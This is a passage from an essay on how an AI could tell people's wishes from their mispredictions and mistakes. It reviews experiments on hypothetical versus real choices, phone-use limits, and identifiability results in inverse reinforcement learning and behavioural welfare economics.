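| Refused to answer at least one | 68% | 0% |
| Left the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Told him off or said it was none of his business | 12% | 0% |
| Ignored the problem and just answered | 32% | 52% |
| Felt angry | 27% | 16% |
| Felt afraid | 2% | 40% |

In the real interviews, 36% of the women politely asked why he wanted to know, but most of those waited until the end, when he invited questions. The women who imagined the interview seem to have wrongly predicted what they would do partly because they wrongly predicted how they would feel. Those who imagined being angry were more likely to imagine objecting. In the real interviews, anger had no detectable connection with objecting, and women who were more afraid were less likely to object.

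The two groups differed in other ways. The women in the real interviews were a little older, and they had applied for the job, so they had more to lose. They also rated their moods on a list, which may have prompted some of them to mention fear, but the list also included anger, which fewer of them reported. These differences are unlikely to explain why 68% of one group said they would refuse to answer a question when nobody in the other group did.

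Woodzicka and LaFrance didn't ask the women what they wished they had done. Some may have been content to stay polite and keep their chance of the job, while others may have gone home wishing they had walked out. An experiment by Swim and Hyers, which Woodzicka and LaFrance cite, comes a little closer to measuring such wishes. Of the women who thought about confronting someone over a sexist remark, 45% said nothing aloud. But the women who stayed silent may not have wished, on reflection, that they had spoken.

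Woodzicka and LaFrance compare their result to Stanley Milgram's work on obedience. People told Milgram they expected most others to disobey an order to hurt someone, but most participants in his experiment obeyed. So asking X about other people won't always produce a better forecast. It probably works best for situations like charity sales, where X has seen what others do.

Money can also widen the gap between imagined and real conduct. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) found that people were more willing to harm someone for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. Neuroskeptic (2012), in *This Is Your Brain On Ethics*, describes a companion experiment in which participants started with £20 and could spend some of it to spare another person electric shocks. Comparing hypothetical choices with conduct again doesn't show whether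 those who kept the money wished they had been kinder.

The second study in *What we say and what we do* found that people's hypothetical answers moved closer to what people did in the real situation as the researchers gave them more information about it. Part of the error therefore seems to come from questions that leave people to fill in the details. This is a problem for Armstrong's proposal that the AI ask only short hypothetical questions, which may avoid creating new preferences but produce worse forecasts.

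Economists call this discrepancy *hypothetical bias*, and know it best from surveys about what people would pay for something, such as cleaner air. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that had measured both hypothetical and real payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, and in some studies it was far higher. If Khambatta and colleagues' participants exaggerated by the median amount, they would actually have paid about $1.62 a month for recommendations aimed at their ideals and $1.36 for the others. This assumes that they exaggerated equally about both; if they didn't, the order could change.

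### A trolley problem with mice

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) had 192 students face a sacrificial dilemma in person. Each student entered a laboratory with a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other one mouse. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and answered "Would you press the button?"

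Among the students who only imagined the choice, 34% said they would not press the button to hurt one mouse and spare five. Among those who faced it in the laboratory, 16% did not press. People disagree about whether pressing is right, so it is hard to say which group was more virtuous. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge a situation they have never been in, or may give hypothetical answers that make them look good.

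Before facing either version, the students had read ten dilemmas and rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice someone in each. Students who approved more of sacrifice were more likely to say they would press the button, but Bostyn and colleagues found no reliable link between these ratings and whether students actually pressed it. They concluded that hypothetical dilemmas are of little use for predicting what people actually do.

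That conclusion was too strong. The students rated what is right, so their ratings couldn't show how well they predict their own conduct. No student predicted a response to the mice and then faced them. Also, finding a reliable link in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two groups differ. When Evans and Brandt (2019) tested the difference directly, it was not significant. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the experiment was too small to settle the matter.

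The choice also may not have felt fully real to the students in the laboratory, who said they had been, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come. Excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results, and most students felt very uncomfortable. Still, someone who half suspects a trick may press more readily than someone who doesn't.

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later paper from Bostyn's group, avoids this problem by using real shocks and human volunteers. Across two studies, 794 participants chose between letting two people receive a painful shock and redirecting it to a third. They had answered written dilemmas two weeks earlier, so this time the researchers could compare each person's answers with what they did. The abstract describes the answers as moderately predictive, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals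 about morality*.

Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn reports that people's first decisions did not help predict their second. (A third is roughly what we would expect if the decisions were unrelated. For example, if 80% of people pressed each time, $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ would switch.) An AI that concluded from the first choice that "this person will harm one to spare two" would have learned nothing useful about the second. It would have learned much more from one participant's explanation, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before".

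Hypothetical answers can help predict real choices years later. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, recruited 301 people who had answered standard trolley problems four or five years earlier. In the new version, the trolley would destroy other participants' $1 bonuses, and pulling a lever changed which ones. The old answers were a statistically significant predictor of the new choices. With this many people, even a weak link can be significant, so the result is compatible with Bostyn's "very modest" one. Together, the two results suggest that hypothetical answers roughly rank people by how they would really choose, though with many exceptions. Neither experiment asked people what they wished they would do.

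### Gyms and snacks

People also mispredict their own behavior when only their own interests are at stake, and these mistakes can cost them money. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied the contracts and attendance of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a contract with a monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 per visit, although they could have paid $10 per visit with a ten-visit pass.

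The contract is indirect evidence of a prediction, since a monthly fee makes sense for someone who expects to go often. But it might also express a wish. Someone who knows they are lazy could choose the monthly fee because it makes each extra visit free, which might get them to go more often. Bad forecasting better explains another of DellaVigna and Malmendier's results. Members who paid extra for the right to cancel each month were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had committed for a year. Many of them also let months pass between their last visit and cancelling. Paying for the right to cancel and then not using it does nothing to encourage exercise, so these members probably overestimated how promptly they would cancel.

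Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen's *Predicting Hunger* (1998) shows one way such forecasts go wrong. They offered about 200 office workers in Amsterdam a choice of healthy and unhealthy snacks, to be delivered a week later. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

| Time of delivery | Hungry when choosing | Full when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Late afternoon, when they would be hungry | 78% | 56% |
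| Just after lunch, when they would be full | 42% | 26% |

People took some account of how hungry they would be next week, but how hungry they were at the time also influenced them, though it had no bearing on next week's appetite. Economists call this *projection bias*, the tendency to expect future tastes to resemble present ones more than they will. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave it a simple formula in 2003. If $u(c,s)$ is how much a person in state $s$ enjoys $c$, a person now in state $s$ predicts that in a future state $s'$ they will enjoy it by

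$$\tilde{u}(c,s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s') + \alpha\,u(c,s)$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, the prediction is correct, and when $\alpha$ is 1, the person assumes they will feel exactly as they do now. Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to X when X is hungry and 2 when X is full. If $\alpha$ is one half, X will predict just after lunch that chocolate will be worth only 6 when X is hungry again. The same bias could explain why comfortable X says "I would save", since X imagines being poor while still feeling financially secure.

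Read and van Leeuwen had people choose a snack in advance, then let them change their minds when the snacks arrived. Many who had picked something healthy switched. The researchers recorded what people chose in advance and what they finally took, but didn't ask what they expected to take or wished they would take. A person who ordered an apple may have expected to want it, or may have expected to want chocolate and hoped that ordering the apple would keep them from choosing chocolate later.

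Despite these failures, changing what people intend does change what they do, though by less. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in which researchers had changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, the experiments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. An intention differs somewhat from both a forecast and a wish, since people can intend to do something while doubting that they will manage it, and can wish for something without planning to do it.

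### Predicted, actual and ideal phone use

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) asked people how much they expected to use their phones and how much they would ideally use them, then recorded their actual use. Between March and July 2020, 1,933 American adults completed the experiment, with an app on their phones tracking their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

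Allcott and colleagues told people their average use of the six apps over the past three weeks and asked them to predict their use over the next three. People could earn a reward if their prediction was within 15 minutes a day of their actual use. Those who received no help in cutting down underestimated their use by 6.1 minutes a day, or only about 4%.

People's phone use was further from what they wished than from what they predicted. When asked about their use over the past three weeks, 42% said it was about right and almost nobody said it was too little. The rest said it was too much, and on average they wished they had used their phones 34% less. The average participant wanted to spend 22% less time on Facebook, or about 15 minutes less a day for someone with average use. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the predictions, because people gave their ideal for all their past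 phone use but predicted their future use of six apps.

Allcott and colleagues also let a random 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app, and the survey encouraged them to choose limits that matched their ideals. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, but many participants could "snooze" a limit when they reached it, usually after a short delay. Most participants acted on their stated wishes without being paid to, and 78% still had limits strict enough to matter in the final weeks. They used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than people without limits, although about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

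A simple version of the economists' model shows how prediction, wish and conduct fit together. Suppose that the benefit a person expects in advance from $x$ hours a day on the apps is $ax - \tfrac{b}{2}x^2$, so that each extra hour is worth less than the one before. When the time comes, temptation makes each hour seem worth an extra $\gamma$ dollars. The person has predicted a temptation of only $\tilde{\gamma}$. If we leave out habits, the three amounts of use are

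$$x_{\text{wished}} = \frac{a}{b}, \qquad x_{\text{predicted}} = \frac{a+\tilde{\gamma}}{b}, \qquad x_{\text{actual}} = \frac{a+\gamma}{b}$$

People would predict the amount they wished for if they foresaw none of the temptation, and their actual use if they foresaw all of it.

To find $b$, Allcott and colleagues offered a separate random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, which makes $b$ about 2.68. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. If the limits removed all temptation and nothing else, that is the gap between actual and wished use, and $\gamma$ is $2.68 \times 24.3/60$, or about $1.09 an hour. The prediction error of 6.1 minutes corresponds to about $0.27 an hour. So people underestimated their temptation by about a quarter, foreseeing roughly 18 of the 24 minutes by which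 they would exceed their own wishes.

An AI that treated these people's predictions as their wishes would therefore give them most of the phone use they wanted to avoid. The exact size of the gap depends on the assumption that limits remove all temptation, which is doubtful because people snoozed their limits. When Allcott and colleagues account for habits, they estimate that without self-control problems, people would use the six apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, a 31% drop.

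People also predicted their response to the payments well, although the situation was new to them. They expected the money to cut their use by 52 minutes a day, and it fell by 56. They correctly predicted that the effect would outlast the payments. In the first three weeks after the payments stopped, people who had received them used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than those who hadn't, and in the next three weeks they used them for 12 minutes a day less.

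But they did little with this knowledge. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance, so they could have begun cutting down early to weaken the habit and earn more later. The model implies that people who took full account of their habits would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day, but they cut it by only about 2 in the second half of the waiting period. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people acted as if they considered only about 10% of the effect of habit. This is an unusual form of projection bias, because people forecast correctly but mostly ignored the future when making their choices. An AI that inferred their beliefs from their choices would wrongly conclude that they didn't know the apps were habit-forming, a mistake it could have avoided by asking them.

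Acting on the wishes brought modest benefits. People with limits reported fewer signs of phone addiction and said their use was closer to their ideal. Overall survey scores improved two to three times as much among those who had shown more interest in cutting down at the start, which suggests that the stated wish helps to identify who will welcome help. But the limits had no statistically reliable effect on general well-being. The participants had volunteered through Facebook and Instagram adverts at the start of the pandemic, and the researchers excluded anyone who already used an app to limit their phone use, so the gap between wishes and forecasts may be larger or smaller for other people.

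### A bad forecast or a wish

All these researchers observed conduct, but they compared it with different things.

| Study | What people said or chose beforehand | The wish |
|---|---|---|
| Epley and Dunning | Self-prediction | Not asked |
| Woodzicka and LaFrance | Self-prediction, from different women | Not asked |
| FeldmanHall and colleagues | Hypothetical choice | Not asked |
| Bostyn and colleagues, mice | Judgement of what is right; self-prediction from different students | Not asked |
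| *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* | Answers to written dilemmas | Not asked |
| Dickinson | Hypothetical choice | Not asked |
| DellaVigna and Malmendier | Choice of contract | Not asked |
| Read and van Leeuwen | Choice of snack for next week | Not asked, though the choice may express it |
| Webb and Sheeran | Intention | Not asked |
| Allcott and colleagues | Self-prediction | Asked, and also expressed through limits |

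Most of this evidence shows that people mispredict their conduct, but not whether they approve of it. Someone who predicts they would act more virtuously than they do may have made a bad forecast, or they may have taken "What would you do?" as a question about the sort of person they want to be and answered sincerely. An AI should correct or ignore a bad forecast, but a wish phrased as a forecast is the kind of information an AI needs if it is trying to serve someone's reflective preferences.

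Several results suggest that people were forecasting badly rather than reporting their wishes. The gym members' mistakes cost them money. Hungry office workers ordered more unhealthy snacks for next week than full ones did, though the two groups probably didn't differ in how they wanted to eat. The people Milgram asked were wrong about what others would do, so they can't have been describing their hopes for themselves. In the phone experiment, raising the reward for an accurate prediction from $1 to $5 didn't change the average prediction. If people had been reporting wishes while privately expecting to use their phones more, the extra money should have given some of them a reason to say so. But an extra $4 may be too little to change many answers, and the $1 reward may already have discouraged wishful ones.

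The other reading explains why so many of the errors flatter the person making them. Epley and Dunning's students could predict their peers' generosity fairly well, so they had the information to predict their own sensibly. They may have set it aside because the question about themselves felt like a question about their values, or they may really have believed that they were more generous than most. Either explanation could also apply to Tanner and Carlson's participants, whose exercise estimates for next week matched their estimates for an ideal world.

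Both readings can be true of the same answer, and the mix probably depends on how the researcher asks the question. The phone users had just seen their own records, were predicting a familiar activity and could earn money for accuracy. Their forecasts reflected little of what they wished they would do. The women imagining the interview had no record to consult and no experience of that fear. Asking them to write what they would do, not what they should do, may have helped keep their ideals out of their answers, but it couldn't make them feel the fear.

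An AI could ask separately, "How much do you expect to use your phone next week?" and "How much would you like to?" If a person's forecast becomes more realistic when they can state their wish separately, the wish probably influenced their original forecast. For familiar activities, the AI may not need the person's forecast, since it can predict next week's phone use from last month's. It has more reason to ask about the wish, which records of past use may not show.

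In an unfamiliar situation, the AI may have to act before it can tell which reading of a person's statement is right. Suppose a woman preparing for an interview tells an AI coach that she would refuse to answer a sexual question. If the coach takes this as a reliable forecast, it may leave her unprepared, whereas if it takes it as a wish, it can help her rehearse a reply she could manage while frightened. But during the interview she might decide that she would rather answer and keep her chance of the job. Her earlier statement doesn't show which decision she would stand by afterwards.

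## Whether behaviour can separate a wish from a mistake

If an AI saw the woman answer the sexual questions politely, it would not know whether she was protecting her chance of getting the job or was too frightened to refuse. Watching her in more interviews would help only if the two explanations predicted different behaviour in at least one of them. This is a problem of *identifiability*, which means whether an unlimited amount of the available kind of data could single out one answer.

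*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that collecting more records of the same kind can't by itself solve this problem. Two possible people could leave exactly the same records but want different things, and an AI that has only the records must treat them alike. If it guesses right about one of them 70% of the time, it can guess right about the other at most 30% of the time, so for at least one of them it is right at most half the time. The AI could tell them apart with a reliable statement of what the person wants, or with an experiment or a justified assumption that rules one of them out.

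### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that human behaviour leaves an AI in this position. They describe a person as having two parts. The reward function $R$ is the person's goal, as in inverse reinforcement learning, with a number for each action in each situation. The *planner* $p$ is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including the person's skill, laziness and biases. If $\pi$ stands for what the person would do in every situation, then

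$$p(R) = \pi$$

The AI has to infer $R$ from $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming that the AI can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

Suppose that X can either order a takeaway or cook, and always orders a takeaway. All of these explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward for takeaway | Reward for cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks whatever has the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
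| Anti-rational: picks whatever has the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: orders a takeaway whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Rational except when tired, and X is tired every evening | 0 | 1 |

If X is rational, the AI should suggest more takeaways. If X is anti-rational or tired, it should help X cook. If X is indifferent, the AI has no reason to do either. The tired X is the one who says, "Stop suggesting these, I'm trying to cook."

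Behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal, because for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a possible planner that ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the AI then does, its loss would be at least half the largest possible loss under some goal that fits the evidence.

If the AI knew that X was rational, it could learn more by watching X in different circumstances. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that, when the environments differ enough, an inferred reward function can carry over to a new environment even if the data don't fully determine it. But new circumstances don't help when the planner is unknown. If X starts cooking once a takeaway costs £30, X could be rational and think a takeaway isn't worth that much, or anti-rational and have wanted to spend the £30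 but failed again.

X's complaint about the suggestions has the same problem, because speaking is also behaviour. An anti-rational X would say the opposite of what X wanted. To use the complaint as evidence, the AI has to assume that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is very reasonable, but X's behaviour can't establish it.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Nobody believes that X is anti-rational, and the explanation seems too contrived. Scientists face a similar problem when many curves fit the same points, and they usually prefer a simple curve. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using a standard measure of complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. $K$ denotes that length, and $c$ denotes the length of a few extra instructions.

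Take any planner and reward function that fit X's behaviour. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so a program for the pair is nearly a program for the behaviour already:

$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c$$

Now start from the shortest program for the behaviour and add the instruction "do this whatever the rewards are". The result is the indifferent planner, $p_\pi$, which we can pair with a reward of zero for everything:

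$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c$$

Together, these two points imply that no explanation of X can be much simpler than the one on which X wants nothing. Similar arguments apply to the rational and anti-rational explanations in the table. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible account of X also adds little more than two minus signs to it. An AI therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to work out whether X likes takeaways or hates them.

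Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than these silly ones. It would have to explain, for example, why seeing an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to specify which choices are irrational, even where people disagree. If this is right, an AI that preferred simple explanations would reject the sensible account. The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible account was one symbol long, but they would need to have the sensible account first.

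People still work out each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some *normative assumptions* that they didn't get from observation. These are assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong later proposed treating a person's mental comparisons as preferences, which is an assumption of this kind.

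Looking inside the person might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it predicted the winner from the cards or from Bob's confidence. But we would have to know what the variables in the code stood for, and nobody can yet read a human brain in that way.

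### How far modest assumptions go

One reply is that an AI needs only a rough theory of how people go wrong and doesn't have to consider every conceivable planner. Psychologists have already learned a lot about human error. Such a theory would also be useful in practice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that AI agents trained without allowing for human biases cooperate poorly with people.

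The usual assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. This rules out the anti-rational X. But it treats errors as random, so an AI that relies on it mistakes a regular error for a strong preference, and the more regular the error, the stronger the preference it infers. If X gives in and orders a takeaway nine evenings out of ten, the usual formula puts the takeaway ahead by $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. At 99 evenings out of 100, the gap is 4.6.

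Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman therefore allowed for particular biases. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, the method infers a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Suppose X orders a box of vegetables on Sunday and a takeaway on Wednesday. If its programmers have decided that impatience is a bias, a program can conclude that X wants to cook but gives in when hungry.

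Another option is to learn the biases from data. In a later version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann praise a 2019 attempt that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors. The method assumes that people are close to noisily rational, and it trains the planner on examples labelled with people's goals. If we know that chess players want to win, for instance, their blunders show how people plan badly. But somebody has to supply those goals and may get them wrong. Some of the 1919 White Sox lost the World Series on purpose, so an AI trained on the assumption that they wanted to win would mistake their deliberate errors for bad planning.

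*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lawrence Chan and colleagues showing that a person's irrationality can help an AI infer their goals, as well as hinder it, when the AI knows what form the irrationality takes. For example, if a person errs more often when two options are close in value to them, their errors show how strongly they prefer one option, whereas error-free choices would show only which one they prefer. It is less clear what happens when the AI's model of the errors is slightly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found little research on how much error the inference can tolerate. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods for modelling human error assume that people's behaviour stays fixed over time, so they would misread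 someone who was gradually learning to cook.

Biechy and colleagues studied what an AI could discover if it already knew roughly what form a bias might take. In their model, a user tries options repeatedly and learns which ones tend to turn out well. A biased user misperceives some of the results. If an option really succeeds with probability $\mu$, and the user sees a success as a success with probability $u$ and a failure as a success with probability $v$, it seems to succeed with probability

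$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

Suppose X tries restaurants, recognises every good meal, and mistakes half of the bad ones for good ones. If a restaurant's meals are good 40% of the time, X will think they are good $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 70\%$ of the time. X will then behave like a more discerning person whose local restaurant really is good 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the two people start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, nobody can distinguish them by their choices, however long the record. In simulations, the researchers trained programs to spot the biased user, and the programs were right 50% of the time.

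But the AI in this proof sees only choices. When Biechy and colleagues let a simulated observer see the actual results as well, it could tell the users apart. An AI that had read reviews of the restaurant might do the same for X, if it could assume that X wants the same things from a meal as the reviewers do.

Experiments can reveal some other biases. Biechy and colleagues also modelled confirmation bias, in which users dismiss more of the failures the more confident they already are. If the AI makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it and a biased one keeps choosing it. In their simulations, separating the two types almost completely took 16 rounds when the AI forced the user to keep choosing that option, and 27 when it waited for the user to choose it. They consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real users and think AI systems should never fabricate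 results. The test also assumes that the person is one of these two types, but a real person might persist out of habit or loyalty.

Inattention causes a similar problem when people compare two things side by side. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds that someone picks one answer over another as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better they would find it after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention they pay, and $\eta$ is any pull towards it for other reasons, such as its length. Suppose 52.5% of people pick the first answer, which makes $\ell$ about 0.1, and that $\eta$ is zero. The answers may be almost equally good ($\Delta = 0.1$, $\beta = 1$), or the first may be far better in a way that people rarely notice ($\Delta = 2$, $\beta = 0.05$). Xing proves that votes alone can't separate the three quantities.

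Uneven attention can even produce the wrong ranking. In Xing's example, A is better than B, B is better than C, and a majority gets each pair right. But B's advantage over C is easy to see and the other differences are hard to see, so the log odds might be 0.5 for B over C and only 0.1 for A over B and for A over C. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these votes are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first instead of A. In 15,001 votes comparing chatbots, Xing found more inconsistency of this general kind than chance would explain, though pooling voters with different tastes could also have produced it.

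Modest assumptions are enough to reject the anti-rational X, and they may be all an AI needs for many everyday predictions. They help much less with X's takeaways. "X wants to cook but gives in" and "X wants to cook on Sundays and wants a takeaway on Wednesdays" can involve the same choices and even the same psychology, but they differ in which choice counts as the error.

### When a longer visit is a worse one

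In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) work out what this ambiguity means for a website's owners who want to make users happy but can see only how long they stay. They compare the owners to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and sees one item at a time, such as a video.

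- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is interested.
- $W$ is the value of what the user could be doing instead during each item.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

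A visit has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v - W$ from each. After that, the user would like to leave but can't until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$ and gives nothing back. The expected net benefit and the expected length of a visit are therefore

$$\text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

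Let $W = 1$ and $v = 2$. If $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.8$, the user enjoys 5 items and then sits through 4 more, so the visit lasts 9 items and the benefit is $5 - 4 = 1$. If $q = 8/9$ and $p = 0$, the user enjoys all 9 items and the benefit is 9. The website records the same average visit length for both users, although the second benefits nine times as much.

It could try to learn more by changing what it shows and seeing how people respond. Kleinberg and colleagues' second example varies only how hard the content is to put down. With $q$ fixed at 0.8, this is what happens as $p$ rises.

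| $p$ | Length of visit | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stops visiting) | 0 |

Every item the website adds is one the user would rather have skipped, so each one reduces the user's benefit by one unit. The reflective self chooses to visit only if the visit is worth it overall. Length therefore keeps growing until the benefit reaches zero, and then the user quits. A website that maximises length will stop just before the user quits, at $p = 5/6$, and leave the user with no benefit, even though its test results would have looked excellent throughout.

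Making content harder to put down isn't always bad, because such content may also be better. Suppose $v$ rises with $p$, so that $v = 2 + p$. The user is then best off when $p$ is about 0.55. Visits at that point last about 6.2 items and the benefit is about 6.5, compared with a benefit of 5 when $p$ is zero. Up to that point, the website helps its users by making visits longer. But if it maximises visit length, it will push $p$ to about 0.9, where visits last about 14.5 items and the benefit is zero.

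The website could learn something by offering time limits like those in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment. A user with $p = 0$ has no use for a limit, while one with $p = 0.8$ might want it. Choosing a limit is also behaviour, so behaviour can reveal more than visit length alone. But the choice is evidence of what the user really wants only if the reflective self has the better claim to speak for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues start from that assumption. Someone who thought the impulsive self's enjoyment also mattered would add it to the benefit, and might find the longer visits less bad.

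### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without hidden goals. They count one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Where someone's choices conflict, as X's do on Sunday and Wednesday, they rank neither option above the other. The resulting ranking never runs in a circle, so nobody can use it to build a money pump.

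An observer can get more verdicts by discarding some of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, and this evidence can come from psychology or brain research as well as from other choices. Suppose someone picks one option after hearing both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, we should go by the first choice. Bernheim and Rangel define a *mistake* as a choice made under suspect conditions that conflicts with the person's choices under sound ones. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. X's choice of the savings account with hidden fees would also count as a mistake.

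Temptation is harder because X probably understands both the vegetables and the takeaway. Some people would trust Sunday's choice because X made it at a distance from temptation, and others would trust Wednesday's because people appreciate a meal properly only when they are hungry. Bernheim and Rangel think that patterns of choice can't settle this. Letting X choose which choice should stand doesn't help, because X would have to do so on Sunday or earlier, again at a distance from temptation. Asking X to choose between that choice and Wednesday's would raise the same question again. We also can't go with whatever X chooses most often, because people may choose badly most of the time and well only when someone presents the information clearly.

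Bernheim and Rangel think addiction can involve a misunderstanding. They argue that repeated drug use disrupts the part of the brain that learns which cues predict a reward, so an addict's choices around those cues rest on bad information. An AI that accepted this would give more weight to what addicts choose when the cues are absent. It could then help Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who might arrange to have no access to the drug, and still respect the willing addict, who would presumably choose the drug anyway. Whether the brain works like this is a factual question, but disregarding X's choice of takeaways on the same grounds would also require ordinary temptation to resemble addiction closely enough, which is partly a question of what we are prepared to call a malfunction.

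The method therefore needs two value judgements. The first is that people's own choices should decide what is good for them. In *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, an earlier summary of the approach, Bernheim and Rangel describe this as an extension of the libertarian respect for freedom of choice. The second is that a choice should be discarded if it came from a misunderstanding, but not if it came from temptation alone. The second judgement matters a great deal because discarding more choices produces more definite verdicts, and a builder who wanted a particular verdict could often get it by treating conflicting choices as suspect.

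### Asking people about what they were shown

Another way to add evidence is to ask people directly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether users would reply to them, share them, linger on them and so on. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

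The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political tweets were also more hostile to the other side (by 0.24 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So for political tweets, what kept people on the site differed from what they said they wanted, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. But users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection of tweets in general, so ranking by engagement did not work against their wishes for most of what Twitter showed them.

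Milli and colleagues then built a third selection for each user from the ten tweets the user had most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection, but the hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's selection, and fewer tweets came from people on that side. The third selection drew on only about 20 tweets per user, half of which the algorithm had picked, so a larger pool might have included civil opponents whom users would have been happy to read. The users were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

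A platform that ranked tweets this way would assume that people's survey answers have more authority than their behaviour while scrolling. That is plausible for someone who clicks on an insult and then says they don't want to see more like it. It is harder to accept when people say they want to hear less from their opponents. People expressed this preference when a researcher asked them to consider each tweet, so it doesn't look like a lapse of self-control. Milli and colleagues also tried a version that used hostility to break ties between tweets that a user had rated equally. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The users hadn't asked for less hostility, so a platform that adopted this version would have to justify reducing it on other grounds.

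## Whether reflection would reach one answer

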